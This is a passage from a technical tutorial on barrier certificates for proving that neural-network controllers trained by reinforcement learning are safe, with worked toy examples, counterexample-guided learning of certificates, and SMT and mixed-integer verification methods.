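# Barrier certificates for verifying controllers trained with reinforcement learning

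## What a barrier certificate proves about a trained controller

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system. If the function satisfies three conditions, the system can never go from a permitted starting state to a state that its designers have marked as unsafe. Engineers use barrier certificates to verify control systems, in which a program reads the state of a machine (its position, speed or temperature, say) and chooses an action that changes it. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) introduced the method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. They took the name from earlier work on validating nonlinear models. Researchers have since applied the method to robots, drones, quantum systems and reinforcement learning (Kranzlmüller, Koller and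 colleagues, 2026, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*).

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a function π that maps each state x to an action u = π(x). The policy is now usually a neural network. Because the training objective is an average, a policy that crashes from one starting state in a million loses almost no reward.

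### Closing the loop

Before verifying a policy, one fixes its weights and turns off any random exploration that training added to its actions. Suppose the machine obeys a known model dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the full state and u is the action. Substituting the policy π(x) for u gives the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), in which the current state alone determines what happens next.

The designer then specifies a set of initial states, in which the system may start, and a set of unsafe states, which it must avoid. A state is reachable if some trajectory from an initial state later passes through it. The system is safe if no reachable state is unsafe.

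A system with a single state variable is enough to show all of this at work. Let dx/dt = x + u. With no control the state runs away from zero exponentially, like a stick tipping over. The policy is a neural network with two neurons,

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For x below −0.5 both ReLU terms are zero and u = 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only ReLU(2x + 1) is active, and the formula reduces to −2x. Above 0.5 the two terms differ by exactly 2, so u = −1. In other words the network computes −2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, as one would expect of a motor with limited force. The closed loop is dx/dt = −x in the middle range, x − 1 to the right of it and x + 1 to the left. Once |x| exceeds 1 the motor is too weak and the state escapes. Let the initial states be those with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states those with |x| ≥ 1.2.

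Here one can solve the equation directly. From any initial state x₀, the solution is x₀e⁻ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero, so the system is safe. But nonlinear equations hardly ever have closed-form solutions, as Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, and a closed loop containing a neural network of realistic size is highly nonlinear.

### Why simulations do not add up to a proof

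An alternative is to simulate the closed loop many times and watch for failures. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, hold that such testing cannot by itself rule failures out, and the small example shows why. Suppose the designer had allowed a slightly larger initial set, |x| ≤ 1.001. The states just beyond 1 now lead to failure, but they make up only about a tenth of one per cent of the set, so a thousand random starting points have a more than one-in-three chance of missing them all. A simulation that does start there can still miss the failure if it is too short. From x = 1.001 the state takes about 5.3 time units to reach 1.2, and from points closer to 1 it takes longer, so a test that stops after five time units would find no failures.

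More simulations shrink the gaps between starting points but don't close them, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with ten values per variable has ten points for the toy system and a million for a system with six variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the state dimension.

A safety proof must cover the closed loop, over unlimited time and from every initial state. Checking that the network alone never picks an obviously bad action is not enough because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, a policy influences which states it will meet next. It may behave acceptably at every step and still drift into a failure over a long run.

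### The conditions in continuous time

The underlying idea is simple. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, put it as a general principle: find a function B that is at most zero on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe state. If such a function exists, the two sets cannot overlap. Unfortunately the principle is useless as a test, because checking it requires knowledge of the reachable states, which is the very thing that is missing. The trick is to replace it with something stronger that one can check state by state. B is a barrier certificate for the closed loop if it is continuously differentiable and

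- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- LB(x) < 0 for every state x at which B(x) = 0.

LB is the Lie derivative of B, the rate at which B changes along the system's motion. Writing f₁, …, fₙ for the components of the closed-loop velocity,

LB(x) = (∂B/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂B/∂xₙ) fₙ(x).

To compute it one needs the gradient of B and the velocity at x, and nothing else. No trajectory enters the calculation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, identify this exchange, of a statement about all trajectories for a statement about single points, as the reason such certificates are practical. (They use the opposite sign, with safe states where the function is at least zero; replacing B by −B translates between the two conventions.)

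We can prove by contradiction that the conditions imply safety. Let x(t) be any trajectory from an initial state, and let b(t) = B(x(t)), so that b(0) ≤ 0. Suppose b is positive at some later time T. Since b is continuous, there is a last moment s before T at which b(s) = 0, and b is positive from just after s until T. The derivative of b at s therefore cannot be negative. But that derivative is LB(x(s)), which the condition on the Lie derivative makes negative because B(x(s)) = 0. This contradiction shows that b never becomes positive. Since B is positive on every unsafe state, the trajectory never enters one.

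The states where B = 0, the zero-level set, form a boundary that trajectories can cross only inwards. The region B ≤ 0 is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The region usually contains more than the reachable states, which is harmless as long as it contains no unsafe states.

The theorem in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), like the original 2004 theorem, applies only to trajectories that remain inside the state space X on which the conditions hold. If the region B ≤ 0 is bounded and lies strictly inside X, this restriction doesn't matter, because a trajectory would have to cross the zero-level set of B before leaving X, which the conditions rule out.

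### Two candidates for the clipped controller

Two candidate barriers for the toy system are B = x² − 0.64 and B = x² − 1.21. Both have gradient 2x, so both have Lie derivative 2x(x + u).

| | B = x² − 0.64 | B = x² − 1.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value on initial states | −0.39 | −0.96 |
| Smallest value on unsafe states | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Zero-level set | x = ±0.8 | x = ±1.1 |
| Lie derivative there | −0.32 | +0.22 |

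At x = 0.8 the policy pushes with u = −1, the velocity is −0.2, and the Lie derivative is 1.6 × (−0.2) = −0.32. By symmetry the value at −0.8 is the same. So x² − 0.64 is a barrier certificate, and with it one has proved the closed loop safe for all time by evaluating a formula at two points. (The policy has kinks at ±0.5, where its slope jumps. They do no harm, since the proof needs only a differentiable B and a continuous velocity.)

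At x = 1.1 the push is again −1, but the velocity is now +0.1 and the Lie derivative is 2.2 × 0.1 = +0.22, so the candidate x² − 1.21 fails. It fails even though the system is safe and the function separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones, as the principle of Dai and colleagues requires. No trajectory from the initial set ever visits x = 1.1, but the checkable conditions still apply there because a method that does not compute the reachable states cannot rule out the unreachable ones.

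A failed candidate is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe, and neither is a failed search, as Dai and colleagues note for polynomial certificates. Sogokon and colleagues give an example in which none exists. Let dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁, start with both variables at or below zero, and call x₁ > 0 unsafe. The system is safe because neither variable can increase while both are non-positive. A polynomial certificate B would have to be zero on the half-line x₁ = 0, x₂ ≤ 0, where the initial states touch the unsafe ones. A polynomial that is zero on half of a line is zero on all of it, so B would also be zero where x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 0. Trajectories from there run straight into the unsafe set, so the region B ≤ 0 would not be invariant. The example is somewhat contrived because the initial and unsafe sets touch, but it proves that a system can be safe without having a polynomial certificate.

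The theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie also allows for an unknown disturbance d in the motion, in which case the condition on the Lie derivative must hold for every value d can take. If an outside force can add as much as 0.1 to the velocity of the toy system, the Lie derivative at x = 0.8 is at most 1.6 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = −0.16, and the certificate is still valid, but it would not be if the force could add 0.2.

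### Why the inequality must be strict

The theorem that Prajna and Jadbabaie published in 2004 required only LB ≤ 0 on the zero-level set, where the version above requires LB < 0. Sogokon and colleagues point out that this weaker condition makes the original theorem unsound in certain degenerate cases, where all its conditions hold but the system is not safe.

A standard example shows that "≤" is not enough in the Lie derivative condition on the zero-level set. Let dx/dt = 1, with initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1, and let B = x³. Then B is at most −1 on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones. The zero-level set is the single point x = 0, where the Lie derivative is 3x² × 1 = 0, so every condition holds with "≤". Yet a state that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe set after two time units. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, uses the mirror image of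 this example and traces the failure to the gradient of B, which vanishes on the boundary. Where the gradient is zero, the Lie derivative is zero whichever way the state is moving. In the proof above, the derivative of b at the moment s would then have to be both at least zero and at most zero, which is not a contradiction because it can be exactly zero.

There are several ways to fix this. Work on neural networks usually uses the strict inequality, as in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). Another option is to keep "≤" and require that the gradient of B be non-zero everywhere on the zero-level set. Wang and colleagues show that, with this requirement and reasonably smooth dynamics, the non-strict condition is equivalent to invariance. They derive this from a 1942 theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which is the forerunner of the whole method.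 In the toy system with B = x² − 1, the push and the drift cancel at x = 1, so the Lie derivative is zero and the strict condition fails, although the region |x| ≤ 1 is invariant. B satisfies Nagumo's version, since its gradient at x = 1 is 2. The continuous-time conditions in *LLM2Cert* (2026) include both the strict inequality and the non-zero gradient. The gradient requirement is redundant, because a zero gradient gives a zero Lie derivative, which the strict inequality already excludes.

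Prajna and Jadbabaie also proposed a sounder condition, which requires LB ≤ 0 at every state, not only where B = 0. B then never increases along any trajectory. This rules out x³, because its Lie derivative, 3x², is positive away from zero. The functions that satisfy the condition form a convex set, which suits optimisation software, but the condition is much harder to satisfy. The valid certificate x² − 0.64 fails it, again because of the state x = 1.1, where its Lie derivative is +0.22.

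### The conditions in discrete time

Many controllers read the state and issue an action at fixed intervals, and the simulators in which policies train advance in steps too. The closed loop is then a rule x⁺ = F(x) that gives the next state from the present one. The requirements on initial and unsafe states stay as they were. In place of the Lie derivative, there must be a constant λ, with 0 ≤ λ < 1, such that

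B(F(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every state x.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) has the same inequality with 1 − λ where λ stands here.

The proof is by induction. B is at most zero at the start. If B(x) ≤ 0 at some step, then λB(x) ≤ 0 because λ is not negative, and so B(F(x)) ≤ 0 at the next step. B is therefore never positive, and the system never enters an unsafe state. The proof uses no derivative, so B need not be differentiable, and no problem like the one with x³ arises. But checking only the states where B = 0 is no longer enough, because the system can jump from B = −0.1 to B = 0.1 in one step without touching the boundary.

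A small λ loosens the condition where B is negative, since B may rise most of the way to zero in a single step, but tightens it where B is positive, since B must then fall to a small fraction of its value. The proof doesn't use the states where B is positive, and the discrete-time condition in *LLM2Cert* omits them. In the sign convention used here, that condition requires B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

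Suppose the toy system advances in steps of 0.1, so that x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u), and take B = x² − 0.64 again. From any state with |x| ≤ 0.8, the next state has |x| ≤ 0.78, so the lighter condition holds and the stepped system is safe. But at x = 1.1 the next state is 1.11, and B rises from 0.57 to about 0.59. No λ below 1 allows that increase, so B fails the condition that covers every state.

### Safety is not success

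A barrier certificate concerns safety in the narrow sense that something bad never happens. Computer scientists distinguish safety from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching its goal. A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, when the state enters the unsafe set, but no finite stretch of a trajectory can refute liveness, because the robot might still reach its goal later.

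A barrier certificate does not prove liveness. Suppose training had left the toy policy with a bias, so that it computes −2x + 0.3, clipped to ±1 as before. At x = ±0.8 the clipped policy still applies full force toward zero, the Lie derivative is still −0.32, and x² − 0.64 proves this controller safe as well. But a state that starts at 0.5 now settles at 0.3, so the controller fails if its task is to bring the state within 0.1 of zero.

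Proving liveness requires other functions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, gives two classical examples: Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory towards a resting point, and ranking functions, which decrease at every step of a program until it terminates. Requirements such as "reach the goal and avoid the obstacles on the way" combine safety and liveness, and a proof must cover both. Prajna's thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, likewise treats safety and eventuality as separate properties, and adds density functions to barrier certificates to cover both.

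### Three tasks that share the same function

People may use barrier functions for quite different purposes. The calculations above are all for finding a certificate for a fixed controller. One takes the policy as given and looks for a B that proves the closed loop safe. If the search succeeds, the policy goes into use unaltered.

No certificate exists when the controller is unsafe. If training had produced the weak policy u = −0.5x, the closed loop would be dx/dt = 0.5x, and a state starting at 0.5 would reach the unsafe set after about 1.75 time units. The certificate conditions imply safety, so no function can satisfy them for this system. The solution is to change the controller, either by retraining it or, as in work that Abate describes, by constructing the controller and its certificate together.

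One can also leave the feeble policy unchanged and correct its actions while it runs. A safety filter checks each proposed action and overrides it when it would endanger the system. The filter often uses a control barrier function, which requires only that some safe action exist in each relevant state, whether or not the policy would choose it. Wang and colleagues call a region control invariant if some choice of actions can keep the state inside it, and forward invariant if a particular controller does so. With B = x² − 0.64, the Lie derivative at x = 0.8 is negative for any action below −0.8. The motor can produce such an action, so B can serve in a filter. The feeble policy proposes −0.4 there, so the filter has to replace it. The proof then covers only the policy together with its filter, because the policy alone still drives the state into the unsafe set.

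## Learning a candidate certificate for a fixed controller

One can guess a certificate for the toy system, but not for a policy with thousands of weights acting on a machine with half a dozen state variables. Researchers instead fit B to data, using software with two parts. A learner adjusts B until it satisfies the three conditions at a finite set of sampled states. B is then a candidate certificate, and a verifier proves or refutes that it satisfies the conditions at all states.

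### Choosing a form for B

The learner needs a family of functions with adjustable coefficients. Polynomials are the traditional choice, and a neural network can represent them if its neurons compute powers of their inputs. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* builds most of its candidates this way because its verifier is an SMT solver, which works best on short formulas. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula, here over real-valued variables, has a solution. One layer of squaring neurons gives a quadratic and a second makes it quartic, so the paper puts purely linear layers in between to keep the degree low. Its certificate for one two-variable benchmark comes from three layers of ten neurons, and only the middle layer computes powers, up to cubes.

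Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh can represent shapes that would require a polynomial of very high degree. The same paper used a ten-layer tanh network for a benchmark with irregular, non-convex initial and unsafe sets. The drawback of tanh networks is that the verifier must handle exponentials.

ReLU networks are harder to use as candidates. Kinks in the policy do no harm, but B has no gradient at a kink, and hence no Lie derivative, so the third condition is undefined there. The 2020 paper excludes ReLU candidates for this reason. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a replacement condition that is both necessary and sufficient, so a solver can use it to prove a ReLU candidate valid or refute it.

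### Samples, velocities and the loss

The learner draws three batches of random states: N_I from the initial set, N_U from the unsafe set and N from the whole state space. At each state in the third batch, it runs the policy once and puts the action into the model to get the velocity. It then computes the gradient of B by automatic differentiation and takes the dot product with the velocity to get LB. In discrete time, the learner simulates one step instead. Neither case requires long trajectories.

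Training then minimises the sum of three terms, one for each condition:

- L_I = (1/N_I) Σ ReLU(B(x) + τ), over the initial samples;
- L_U = (1/N_U) Σ ReLU(τ − B(x)), over the unsafe samples;
- L_D = (1/N) Σ ReLU(LB(x) + τ), over those samples from the whole space with |B(x)| ≤ ε.

Each ReLU is zero when the sample satisfies its condition by a margin of at least τ, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The third condition applies only to states with B(x) = 0, which random samples almost never hit, so the learner uses a band of width ε on either side. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) uses the same three-part loss, with a general increasing function in place of ReLU. For a discrete-time system, ReLU(B(F(x)) − λB(x) + τ) replaces the summand of L_D, and the sum runs over all N samples.

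### What a margin buys

Let the candidates for the toy system be B = x² − c, where c is the only number to learn. A choice of c is valid exactly when 0.25 ≤ c < 1. Let the samples be the multiples of 0.2 from −1.2 to 1.2, and let ε = 0.1.

Without a margin, c = 0.2 has zero loss. B is −0.04 at the outermost initial samples, ±0.4, but +0.05 at 0.5, which is also an initial state, so the candidate is invalid. With a margin of 0.1, the samples at ±0.4 each incur a penalty of 0.06, and training pushes c upwards.

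The margin also penalises the valid candidate c = 0.25, where B(0.4) = −0.09. It requires B to rise from −τ to τ between the initial and the unsafe states, so B must be steep if the two sets lie close together.

A faulty candidate can also meet the margin at every sample if it is steep enough. The function 10(x² − 0.2) has the same zero-level set as the faulty candidate, but B(0.4) = −0.4, which easily satisfies the margin, and the loss is again zero. A margin proves nothing without a limit on how fast B can change. If B changes by at most K per unit of distance and every initial state lies within a distance r of a sample, a margin of Kr is enough to prove the first condition, but ordinary training does not provide such a K.

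In practice, the margin mainly helps candidates pass verification more often. The 2020 paper found that a learner that stops as soon as every sample is on the correct side tends to return a candidate whose values are barely past the threshold, which the verifier easily refutes. The paper therefore adds a reward for going further past the threshold, at one ten-thousandth of the rate of the penalty, and caps it so that training doesn't improve one condition at the expense of the others.

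### The gaps between samples

With c = 1.21 and the same margin of 0.1, the initial and unsafe samples contribute no loss. B is −0.21 at x = ±1.0 and 0.23 at x = ±1.2, so no sample falls in the band and L_D is an empty sum. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the candidate x² − 1.21 fails at x = 1.1.

The samples in this example were chosen to miss the band, but the same problem occurs in real training. According to the 2020 paper, the learner tends to shape B so that no sample lies in the band, because this quickly reduces the loss. Widening the band did not help. Replacing the penalty for bad samples in the band with a reward for good ones fixed the problem, because an empty band then receives no reward.

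Even a well-designed loss covers only finitely many states, so penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself verify a certificate (*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, 2026). Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid this problem by training on whole sets of states, and need no separate verification afterwards. The more common approach is to train on samples and then use a verifier to search for violations that the samples missed.

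### The counterexample-guided loop

The verifier receives the negation of the three conditions and searches for a state x that satisfies any part of it:

- x is initial and B(x) > 0, or
- x is unsafe and B(x) ≤ 0, or
- B(x) = 0 and LB(x) ≥ 0.

If the verifier proves that no such state exists, B is a barrier certificate. Otherwise it returns a violating state, called a counterexample, and training resumes with that state added to the training data. For c = 1.21, the verifier would return 1.1 or −1.1. With that state added, every c from 1.11 to 1.31 has a positive loss, because for those values the new sample lies in the band and has a positive Lie derivative.

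This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It was originally a way to write computer programs automatically, and Abate traces it to 2006 work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues.

Adding one counterexample to a thousand data points has little effect on a loss averaged over all of them, and finding more counterexamples with a solver is slow. The 2020 paper's software therefore samples random points around each counterexample. Because B is continuous, most of these points probably violate the same condition. The software then moves them along the gradient, towards states where the violation is worse, before adding them to the data. It also checks the conditions on initial and unsafe states first, and checks the Lie derivative condition, by far the hardest for the solver, only if those two hold.

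On eight benchmarks, the loop needed between one and eight rounds, starting from 500 or 1,000 samples. On one of them, steering an aircraft around an obstacle, an earlier neural method that sampled the state space uniformly and verified only at the end used about 2.1 million samples. The paper attributes the difference to the loop's small initial data set and the counterexamples that enlarge it. On that benchmark, however, the first candidate passed, so 500 random samples were enough without any counterexamples.

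### Why the loop may never end

Each counterexample rules out some candidates, but infinitely many may remain. Suppose the learner for the toy system uses no margin and always picks the smallest c that fits its sampled initial states, starting with c = 0.16. The verifier could return any initial state beyond √c. If it always returns the one a tenth of the way from √c to 0.5, then √c approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so every candidate fails, although any c from 0.25 up to 1 would have worked. Here even a tiny margin helps, because it puts c a fixed amount above the value that the latest counterexample requires, so c passes 0.25 after finitely many rounds.

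The search can also fail for less contrived reasons. There may be no certificate of the chosen form, training may get stuck at a poor solution, or the solver may run out of time. Some solvers, such as dReal, which handles exponentials and trigonometric functions, work to a numerical tolerance and can report a counterexample that only nearly violates a condition. Edwards and colleagues note that the loop may then continue even though the current candidate is valid. Such a false alarm wastes time but never leads to a false proof. Finally, the controller may be unsafe, in which case no certificate exists.

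The user can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the software reaches its limit on rounds and stops. Proving the controller unsafe requires a trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one. A counterexample isn't enough, since it may be an unreachable state, like x = 1.1 in the toy system.

Edwards and colleagues ran their software ten times on a safety problem with eight state variables, changing only the random starting weights and samples. Seven runs found a certificate within the limit of 25 rounds. Those certificates prove that the system is safe, so the other three runs failed because of the search, not because the system is unsafe.

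A safe system may have no certificate that meets the conditions used by Edwards and colleagues. They say that one always exists, citing a 2018 theorem by Ratschan, but the theorem requires a system that remains safe under small disturbances. A system that never moves is safe whenever its initial and unsafe sets are separate, yet all its Lie derivatives are zero, so no function can satisfy the strict inequality in the conditions. Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee a certificate in the form that the learner uses.

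### A vehicle with a fixed neural controller

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to steer a vehicle along a path, froze its weights, and then looked for a certificate. Their paper, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, is an early study of a fixed controller. Much of the literature instead lets the controller change during the search for B.

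The vehicle moves at a constant speed V, and the controller sets only its rate of turn. For a straight path, two variables describe the state: the distance d from the path and the angle θ between the path and the vehicle's heading. The paper's equations simplify to

dd/dt = V sin θ, dθ/dt = −h(d, θ),

where h is the network. It has a single hidden layer of between 10 and 1,000 neurons with a tanh activation, which makes 41 parameters in the smallest version and 4,001 in the largest.

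The reinforcement learning step used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, to search for a policy. CMA-ES draws a population of weight vectors, simulates the vehicle with each, and shifts the next population towards those with the lowest cost. The cost is the sum of squared distance errors, angle errors and steering effort over the run, plus a penalty for finishing far from the end of the path. In the ten-neuron example, the population was 152 and the search ran for at most 50 generations.

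Tuncali and colleagues used the certificate B = W − ℓ, where W is a quadratic function of d and θ and ℓ is a constant. They fitted W by linear programming instead of gradient descent. This was possible because a quadratic is linear in its coefficients, so requiring W to be positive at a simulated state and to decrease along the simulated trajectory gives linear inequalities. They then used dReal to search the region between the initial and unsafe states for a point where the Lie derivative of W was at least −10⁻⁶. They ran a new simulation from any such point, added its inequalities and solved the linear program again. Once dReal found no more violations, they chose ℓ so that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contained every initial state and no unsafe one, and confirmed both with further dReal queries.

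This requires more than the barrier conditions do, because W must decrease throughout the region in between, not only on the zero-level set. The toy system cannot meet this requirement because it stands still at x = 1, where the Lie derivative of any W is zero. However, the hard query does not involve ℓ, so one can adjust the boundary afterwards without repeating the query.

The initial states had |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, or 11.25 degrees. The unsafe states lay outside the rectangle |d| ≤ 5, |θ| ≤ π/2 − ε, for a small ε. The paper shows one of the resulting ellipses, which lies between the two rectangles. This ellipse proves that a vehicle that starts close to the path and roughly aligned with it never strays five units from it or turns at right angles to it, however long it drives. The times below are averages over 30 runs with different initial simulations.

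| Hidden neurons | Rounds to find W | Seconds per dReal query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Tuncali and colleagues conclude that the approach scales well with the number of neurons. Their results partly support this, since a network with a thousand neurons took under three minutes to verify. But the networks with 300 and 500 neurons took several times longer than the largest one, which they attribute to dReal's heuristics for splitting the search region. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how long its proof will take. The system had two state variables in every test, so the table doesn't show how the method scales with more. The certificate also covers only a straight path, although the network was trained on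 one with bends.

### FOSSIL

Later work used the same loop but expanded the candidates from quadratics to neural networks. The best-known implementation is FOSSIL (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), an open-source tool for barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added support for discrete-time systems, more kinds of certificate, and the option of learning a controller along with the certificate.

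The user writes a short configuration file that specifies the equations of motion, the type of certificate, the initial and unsafe sets (such as boxes or spheres), the number of samples to draw from each set, the size and activation function of each layer of B, and the solver. Z3 handles only polynomials, while dReal and CVC5 also accept functions such as sines and exponentials. A user who writes Python instead of a configuration file supplies the equations twice, once in a form that the training library can evaluate on batches of numbers and once as symbolic expressions for the solver. The two versions must agree because the proof covers only the symbolic one.

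The learner trains B on the samples with a loss like the one above. The translator then turns the network into an explicit formula and rounds its coefficients, since training tends to leave some around 10⁻⁸ that slow the solver down. Rounding changes B slightly, but the solver checks the rounded version, so any proof applies to that version. The solver either proves that B is a valid certificate or returns a counterexample. If it returns a counterexample, the consolidator generates the cloud of neighbouring points and passes them to the learner along with the counterexample. The loop ends when the solver proves a certificate or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, ten by default. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses FOSSIL to produce certified examples as training data.

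To verify a fixed policy with FOSSIL, one substitutes the policy's formula into the equations of motion and treats the result as a system with no control input. The published benchmarks provide little evidence of how well this would work for a policy of realistic size. Most of the benchmark systems have either no controller or one that FOSSIL learned itself, and the learned controllers in the 2023 tests had fewer than ten neurons in their hidden layer. A trained policy with hundreds of neurons would make the formula in every Lie derivative query far longer.

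## Checking the candidate over every state

Given the candidate B and the closed loop, the verifier must find a state that violates one of the conditions or prove that none exists. For B = x² − 0.64 and the clipped policy, checking the Lie derivative condition means searching for a number x such that

x² − 0.64 = 0 and 2x(x + u) ≥ 0, with u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1).

For a discrete-time system, the search is for a state with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(F(x)) > 0.

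Existing tools for neural networks can do much of this checking. Marzari and colleagues classify most of them as step-wise because they analyse a single evaluation of the policy, not a trajectory. Step-wise analysis is enough here because each condition concerns a single state, and the proof that the conditions imply safety extends the result to all later times.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it always settles the claim, given enough time. An unsound verifier is no use for a safety proof. An incomplete one may still be useful, because failing to settle a valid candidate results in a missing certificate rather than an accident. Completeness also matters less in practice than in theory, because users normally set a time limit, and even a complete verifier may reach it before settling the claim.

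### SMT solvers

An SMT solver accepts the formula above almost as written. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which proves the condition, or "satisfiable", with a counterexample.

Each ReLU term is a choice between two linear cases, so a small formula is easy to handle. The toy policy has two neurons, so there are four combinations of cases. One is impossible, since 2x + 1 cannot be negative while 2x − 1 is positive. The other three correspond to the sloping piece and the two flat pieces of the clipped line, and the solver can check them one at a time. The equation x² = 0.64 holds only at x = ±0.8. Both points lie on flat pieces, and the Lie derivative at each is −0.32, so the formula has no solution. A policy with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Marzari and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

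If B and the equations of motion are polynomials, Z3 can decide each case exactly. It uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space into finitely many cells such that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell, so testing one point per cell is enough. Ren and colleagues point out that this check is sound and complete for polynomial systems.

Sines, exponentials and tanh neurons need a different approach. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that with such functions the question is undecidable over an unbounded space, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Solvers such as dReal therefore work on a bounded box. dReal computes an interval that contains every value an expression can take on the box, cuts away the parts where the formula cannot hold, splits what remains and repeats. It stops when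 nothing is left or when it finds a place where the formula holds to within a user-chosen tolerance δ.

The solver returns either "unsatisfiable", which proves that the exact formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that a weakened formula has one. The weakened formula replaces B(x) = 0 with |B(x)| ≤ δ and LB(x) ≥ 0 with LB(x) ≥ −δ, so it can have a solution even when the exact formula has none.

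In the toy system, B = x² − 0.99 is a valid certificate. At x = 1, B is 0.01 and the Lie derivative is zero, so with δ = 0.01 this point satisfies the weakened formula and dReal may report it. The report would be a false alarm, because B is not zero there. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula has no solution either, so dReal must return a proof. However, a smaller tolerance generally makes the search longer, and 0.001 would again be too coarse for a certificate even closer to failing.

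Hu and colleagues faced a related problem with Lyapunov functions, whose derivative must be negative everywhere except at the resting point, where it is zero. Near that point, the solver's intervals are too wide to determine the derivative's sign. They excluded a small ball around the point from the search region and proved stability inside it separately, using a linear approximation. A barrier certificate usually avoids this problem because its Lie derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and a stable resting point normally lies well inside the region where B is negative.

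### Exact methods for ReLU networks

When B, the policy and the equations of motion are all piecewise linear, a verifier can hand the search to a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron y = ReLU(z) gets a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a known lower bound l < 0 and a known upper bound h > 0, four linear constraints reproduce the neuron exactly:

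y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hs, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 they force y = z, and with s = 0 they force y = 0.

Suppose the toy system advances in steps of 0.1 and the candidate is B = |x| − 0.8, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.8. The program maximises B at the next state over all present states with B(x) ≤ 0. The maximum is −0.02, which it reaches at x = ±0.8, where the next state is ±0.78. Since the maximum is not positive, no step leaves the region. A positive maximum would have come with the state that attains it, and so with a counterexample. The optimiser need not find the exact maximum either: it can stop as soon as it has shown that the maximum is at most zero. (Rounding errors in the optimiser are a separate matter, which comes up later.)

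In continuous time, it is often more convenient to list the linear regions of B. A ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedra, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs. Within a region, B(x) = w·x + b for a fixed vector w, so the gradient is w and the Lie derivative is w·f(x). The Lie derivative condition matters only in regions that meet the zero-level set.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) presents a verifier based on this idea. The verifier divides the state space into small boxes, computes bounds on B over each box and keeps the boxes where B might be zero. In each of these boxes, it finds which neurons could switch on or off. It then uses linear programs to eliminate the on/off combinations that never occur where B = 0, and a nonlinear program to search each remaining region for a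 violation.

On a two-variable benchmark without a controller, the method verified a candidate with 64 neurons in 2 seconds and one with 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds. The larger network had 548 regions that met the boundary. dReal took 1.3 seconds to verify a candidate with 32 neurons but did not finish checking the one with 64 neurons within three hours. Part of the method's advantage probably comes from considering only the boundary from the start.

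The word "exact" in the title describes the condition being tested. If the machine's equations are nonlinear, the optimisation problem in each region may have several local optima, and an ordinary optimiser can stop at one and miss a violation elsewhere. Ren and colleagues stress that the earlier method's guarantee holds only if the optimiser finds the true optimum of every problem, which is hard to establish for nonlinear problems.

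### Bounds and splitting

Bound propagation uses simpler computations. The verifier takes a whole set of states and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds for B and its Lie derivative over that set. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the barrier conditions hold, it splits the set and computes new bounds for each piece.
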